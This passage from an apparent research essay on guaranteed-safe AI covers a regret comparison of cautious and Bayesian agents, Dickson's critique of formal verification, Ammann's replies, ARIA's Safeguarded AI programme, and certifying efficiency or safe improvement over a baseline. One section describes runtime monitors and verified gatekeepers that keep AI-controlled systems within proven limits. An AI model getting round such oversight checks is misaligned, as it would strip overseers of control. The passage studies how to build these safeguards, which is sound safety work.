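| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The cautious agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right estimate and far better than one with a badly wrong estimate. In the mostly safe worlds, its caution increased its regret. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret there, so its median regret is equivalent to 99 such pulls. The protection against catastrophe didn't depend on which kind of world was common, but good performance did. The tests involved no states and very few hypotheses, so they provide little evidence on whether the method could handle a model of a power grid, let alone a society.

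### Dickson's critique and the replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is the most detailed published attack on the whole approach. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software was free of certain bugs but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only a fifth of the risk to software.

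Dickson's other objections concern what a good enough model would take:

- The threats that matter most are too complex to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.
- Measurements of the starting conditions are missing. A multi-year project mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
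- AI will help with proofs but not, until it is too late, with modelling.
- A customer can't easily tell whether the machine on the table is the machine in the proof.

One commenter objected that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious plan than the real one, since Dalrymple and colleagues speak of DNA synthesizers that cannot make *certain* pathogens. That is partly fair, because checking an order against a list of banned sequences takes hardly any biology. But Dickson's objection does apply to their paper's screening example, whose world model relates molecular structure to disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds is even harsher about proposals of this kind and compares the microbiology they require to a thousand years of progress. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

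Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, from early 2025, grants that the guarantees concern a model and that the model will be imperfect. Ammann answers that the model needs to be accurate, not exact. A model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 can be entirely correct without complete data about the starting conditions. Instead of promising zero failures, a guarantee can be a proven upper bound on the probability of failure, or a weaker proof that an estimate will approach the right value with enough computation.

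This reply seems right to me for safety limits, provided someone can build a model that is both sound and tight enough to be useful. In Ammann's robotics example, a table-tennis robot beats most humans after training in a simulation that approximates the bat's rubber with three extra springs. The example falls short of that standard because nobody has certified how large the simulation's error is.

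The reply is much weaker for optimality. If a model implies only that two cooling plans will both keep the temperature below 50, then both meet the limit, but we can't tell which is cooler. An efficiency proof needs inequalities between policies, and a model made deliberately vague about outcomes may not imply them.

### Withdrawing a guarantee

Ammann, like Dalrymple and colleagues, would use a *runtime monitor* to withdraw the guarantee if observations contradict the model. A simpler backup system then takes over, since switching off isn't always an option. A car on a motorway, for example, still needs a driver. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period only, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless a verifier approves it again.

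Ammann describes a design that makes verification easier. An advanced controller runs the system, with a conservative controller as backup. The verifier only has to check a couple of steps ahead and confirm that the conservative controller could still bring the system back to safety, rather than prove that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely.

It is sensible to monitor even a system with a real guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional. The limit holds as long as the uncertainty set contains the truth, and the monitor looks for evidence that it doesn't. That evidence may still come too late. If P's effects are irreversible, learning that the world is like model 2 does not help the stakeholders who have just received 2 and 1.

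A monitor helps little with efficiency, because it can detect a world outside the model set but not a better policy within it. Suppose the system runs R and the world is like model 1. P would give both stakeholders 1 more, but every observation fits the set, so the monitor raises no alarm. There is also no obvious backup. A safety system can fall back on a policy that people already know to be tolerable, whereas a bargain that has lost its efficiency certificate has to be solved again with a new model.

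### Where ARIA's programme stands

The Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for letting powerful AI act only through verified gatekeepers. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme had stopped selecting a team for its machine-learning strand. General AI models had improved faster than expected, and many of the abilities the team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive without it. The programme would instead widen its toolkit for mathematical assurance to cover software, hardware and systems of several AI agents. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control.

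The second programme thesis, which Ammann wrote as programme director in May 2026, gives another reason for the change. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with applications in cybersecurity. At that point the tooling was fully funded, some of the money for applications was unallocated, and the programme was due to end in late 2027.

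This narrows the practical gap between the programme and its critics, because code is close to being its own world model and Dickson also recommends verifying it. The programme still has wider aims, including models that combine Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and controllers with monitors and backups for energy or transport. Ammann also treats Dickson's point about the machine on the table as an open problem, since other organisations will need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system they are using.

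For models of climate, ecology and the economy, however, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A bargain on behalf of a whole society would depend on such models. A consistent model can still be false, in which case a safety proof or an efficiency proof based on it may not hold in the real world.

### Approximate efficiency and named rivals

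If exact efficiency is too fragile, a designer can try to certify something weaker. The table gives two measures for the four original policies. The middle columns show the largest amount by which any rival beats the policy for *both* stakeholders. The last column shows the worst change for either stakeholder, assuming that without a new policy they would get (5, 4) in either model.

| Policy | Largest shared gain from a rival, model 1 | Largest shared gain from a rival, model 2 | Worst change from (5, 4) |
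|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 5 | −3 |
| R | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| S | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| T | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In both models, we can certify that R is approximately efficient, meaning that no rival improves everyone's return by more than 1. Because this claim holds for every model in the set, it also holds in the world if the set contains the true model. If the true model lies just outside the set, the guarantee weakens gradually. When every true return is within $e$ of its value in some model in the set, R's guaranteed returns fall by at most $e$ and the bound of 1 rises by at most $2e$, by the argument used earlier for a single model. Exact efficiency, by contrast, can be lost entirely under the same error.

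R's safety proof is not perfectly robust either. The second stakeholder gets exactly the limit of 5 in model 2, so any unfavourable error there violates the limit, if only slightly.

A certificate of approximate efficiency still depends on knowing the rival policies. For example, including policy U among them would raise R's figure in model 1 from 1 to 2. The certificate also limits only the gains that everyone shares, as the example with policy Z showed.

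Another option is to name the rivals and certify only that none of them dominates the policy in any model. Inventing U doesn't refute this claim, because U wasn't on the list. A short list also removes the main computational obstacle for linear problems with interval coefficients. The general test is co-NP-complete because it has to search every direction in which the plan could change, whereas naming a rival fixes the direction and leaves only arithmetic. For example, moving from Hladík's plan (6, 6) to the rival (2, 9) changes the plan by $(-4, 3)$. The first stakeholder's most favourable coefficients for this move are 2 and 2.5, which give $-8 + 7.5 = -0.5$. That stakeholder therefore loses under all coefficients in the intervals, so (2, 9) never dominates (6, 6).

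The value of such a certificate depends on its list of rivals. P passes in model 1 against any rivals from the original table, and it passes in both models if the list is empty. A list that includes current practice and each stakeholder's own proposal would be harder to dismiss as rigged.

### Improvement on a baseline

A third possibility is to certify that a policy is better than what people have now. It requires

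$$v_i(\pi, m) \ge v_i(b, m) \quad \text{for every stakeholder } i \text{ and every model } m \in \mathcal U,$$

where $b$ is the baseline policy, with strict inequalities if everyone is to gain. This is a safety limit that moves with the model. With a baseline of (5, 4) in both models, only R improves on it for both stakeholders in both. P would leave them 3 worse off in model 2. T, which is efficient in both models, costs the first stakeholder 1 in model 1.

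The safety proof compares only the candidate policy and the baseline, so it can't be refuted by finding another policy. There may be no policy that is efficient in every model, but there is always one that is at least as good as the baseline, namely the baseline itself.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, worked this out for Markov decision processes with a single return. Their setting is a hospital or an investor with records from its current policy, a model fitted to those records and a bound on the model's error for each state and action. They look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement,

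$$\max_\pi \; \min_{m \in \mathcal U} \; \big( v(\pi, m) - v(b, m) \big).$$

Both returns inside the brackets come from the same model. A more common test accepts a new policy only if its worst return is at least as high as the baseline's best, which can be far too strict. In one of their examples, an uncertain event affects both policies, so the baseline returns 10 or −10 and the new policy returns 11 or −9. The common test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although it is better by 1 either way. The test would also reject the baseline if it were compared with itself, because −10 is less than 10.

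The best improvement may require randomising. In another example, one action gains 1 over the baseline in one model and nothing in the other, while a second action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them by coin flip guarantees an expected gain of 1/2. Similarly, in the four-policy table, running R with probability 2/3 and S with probability 1/3 would guarantee both stakeholders an expected gain of 4/3, compared with 1 for R alone. I would hesitate to recommend randomising for a policy that a society adopts once, because if the draw selects S and model 1 is true, both stakeholders end up 2 below the baseline.

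Petrik and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard, and so is finding the model in which a given policy compares worst with the baseline. So for policies that act over time, comparing a policy with even one named rival can be hard over a whole set of transition probabilities. With a short list of models, one can evaluate both policies in each. The problem also becomes tractable if the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly. They assume this in their practical algorithm because the records mostly come from running the baseline. If the assumption is wrong, the guarantee no longer follows.

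The algorithm was tested on a simulated customer-service problem and on trading energy with a battery. It departed from the baseline only where the model was good, and it gave the best results in most cases. Trusting the fitted model outright could do considerably worse than the baseline when data were scarce.

Later work usually allows a small loss and a small chance of error. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes the standard version, which requires a chosen level of confidence that the new policy falls short of the old one by no more than a chosen amount. A widely used method departs from the old policy only for actions that appear often enough in the data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same idea and warns that a formal guarantee requires a lot of data for every state and action.

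These methods compare policies on a single return. With several stakeholders, the new policy has to pass the comparison for each of them under every model. A thousand people and twenty models make 20,000 conditions, and perhaps only the baseline will meet them all. A stakeholder left out of the comparison may also end up worse off than before.

A certified improvement is not necessarily a good choice. R2 also improves on the baseline of (5, 4) for everyone, although R dominates it across models. Much also depends on who sets the baseline. If it were (3, 2) in both models, T would also pass, although one stakeholder gets 4 whichever model is true. If it were (7, 6), nothing in the table would pass, and the stakeholders would keep what they have.
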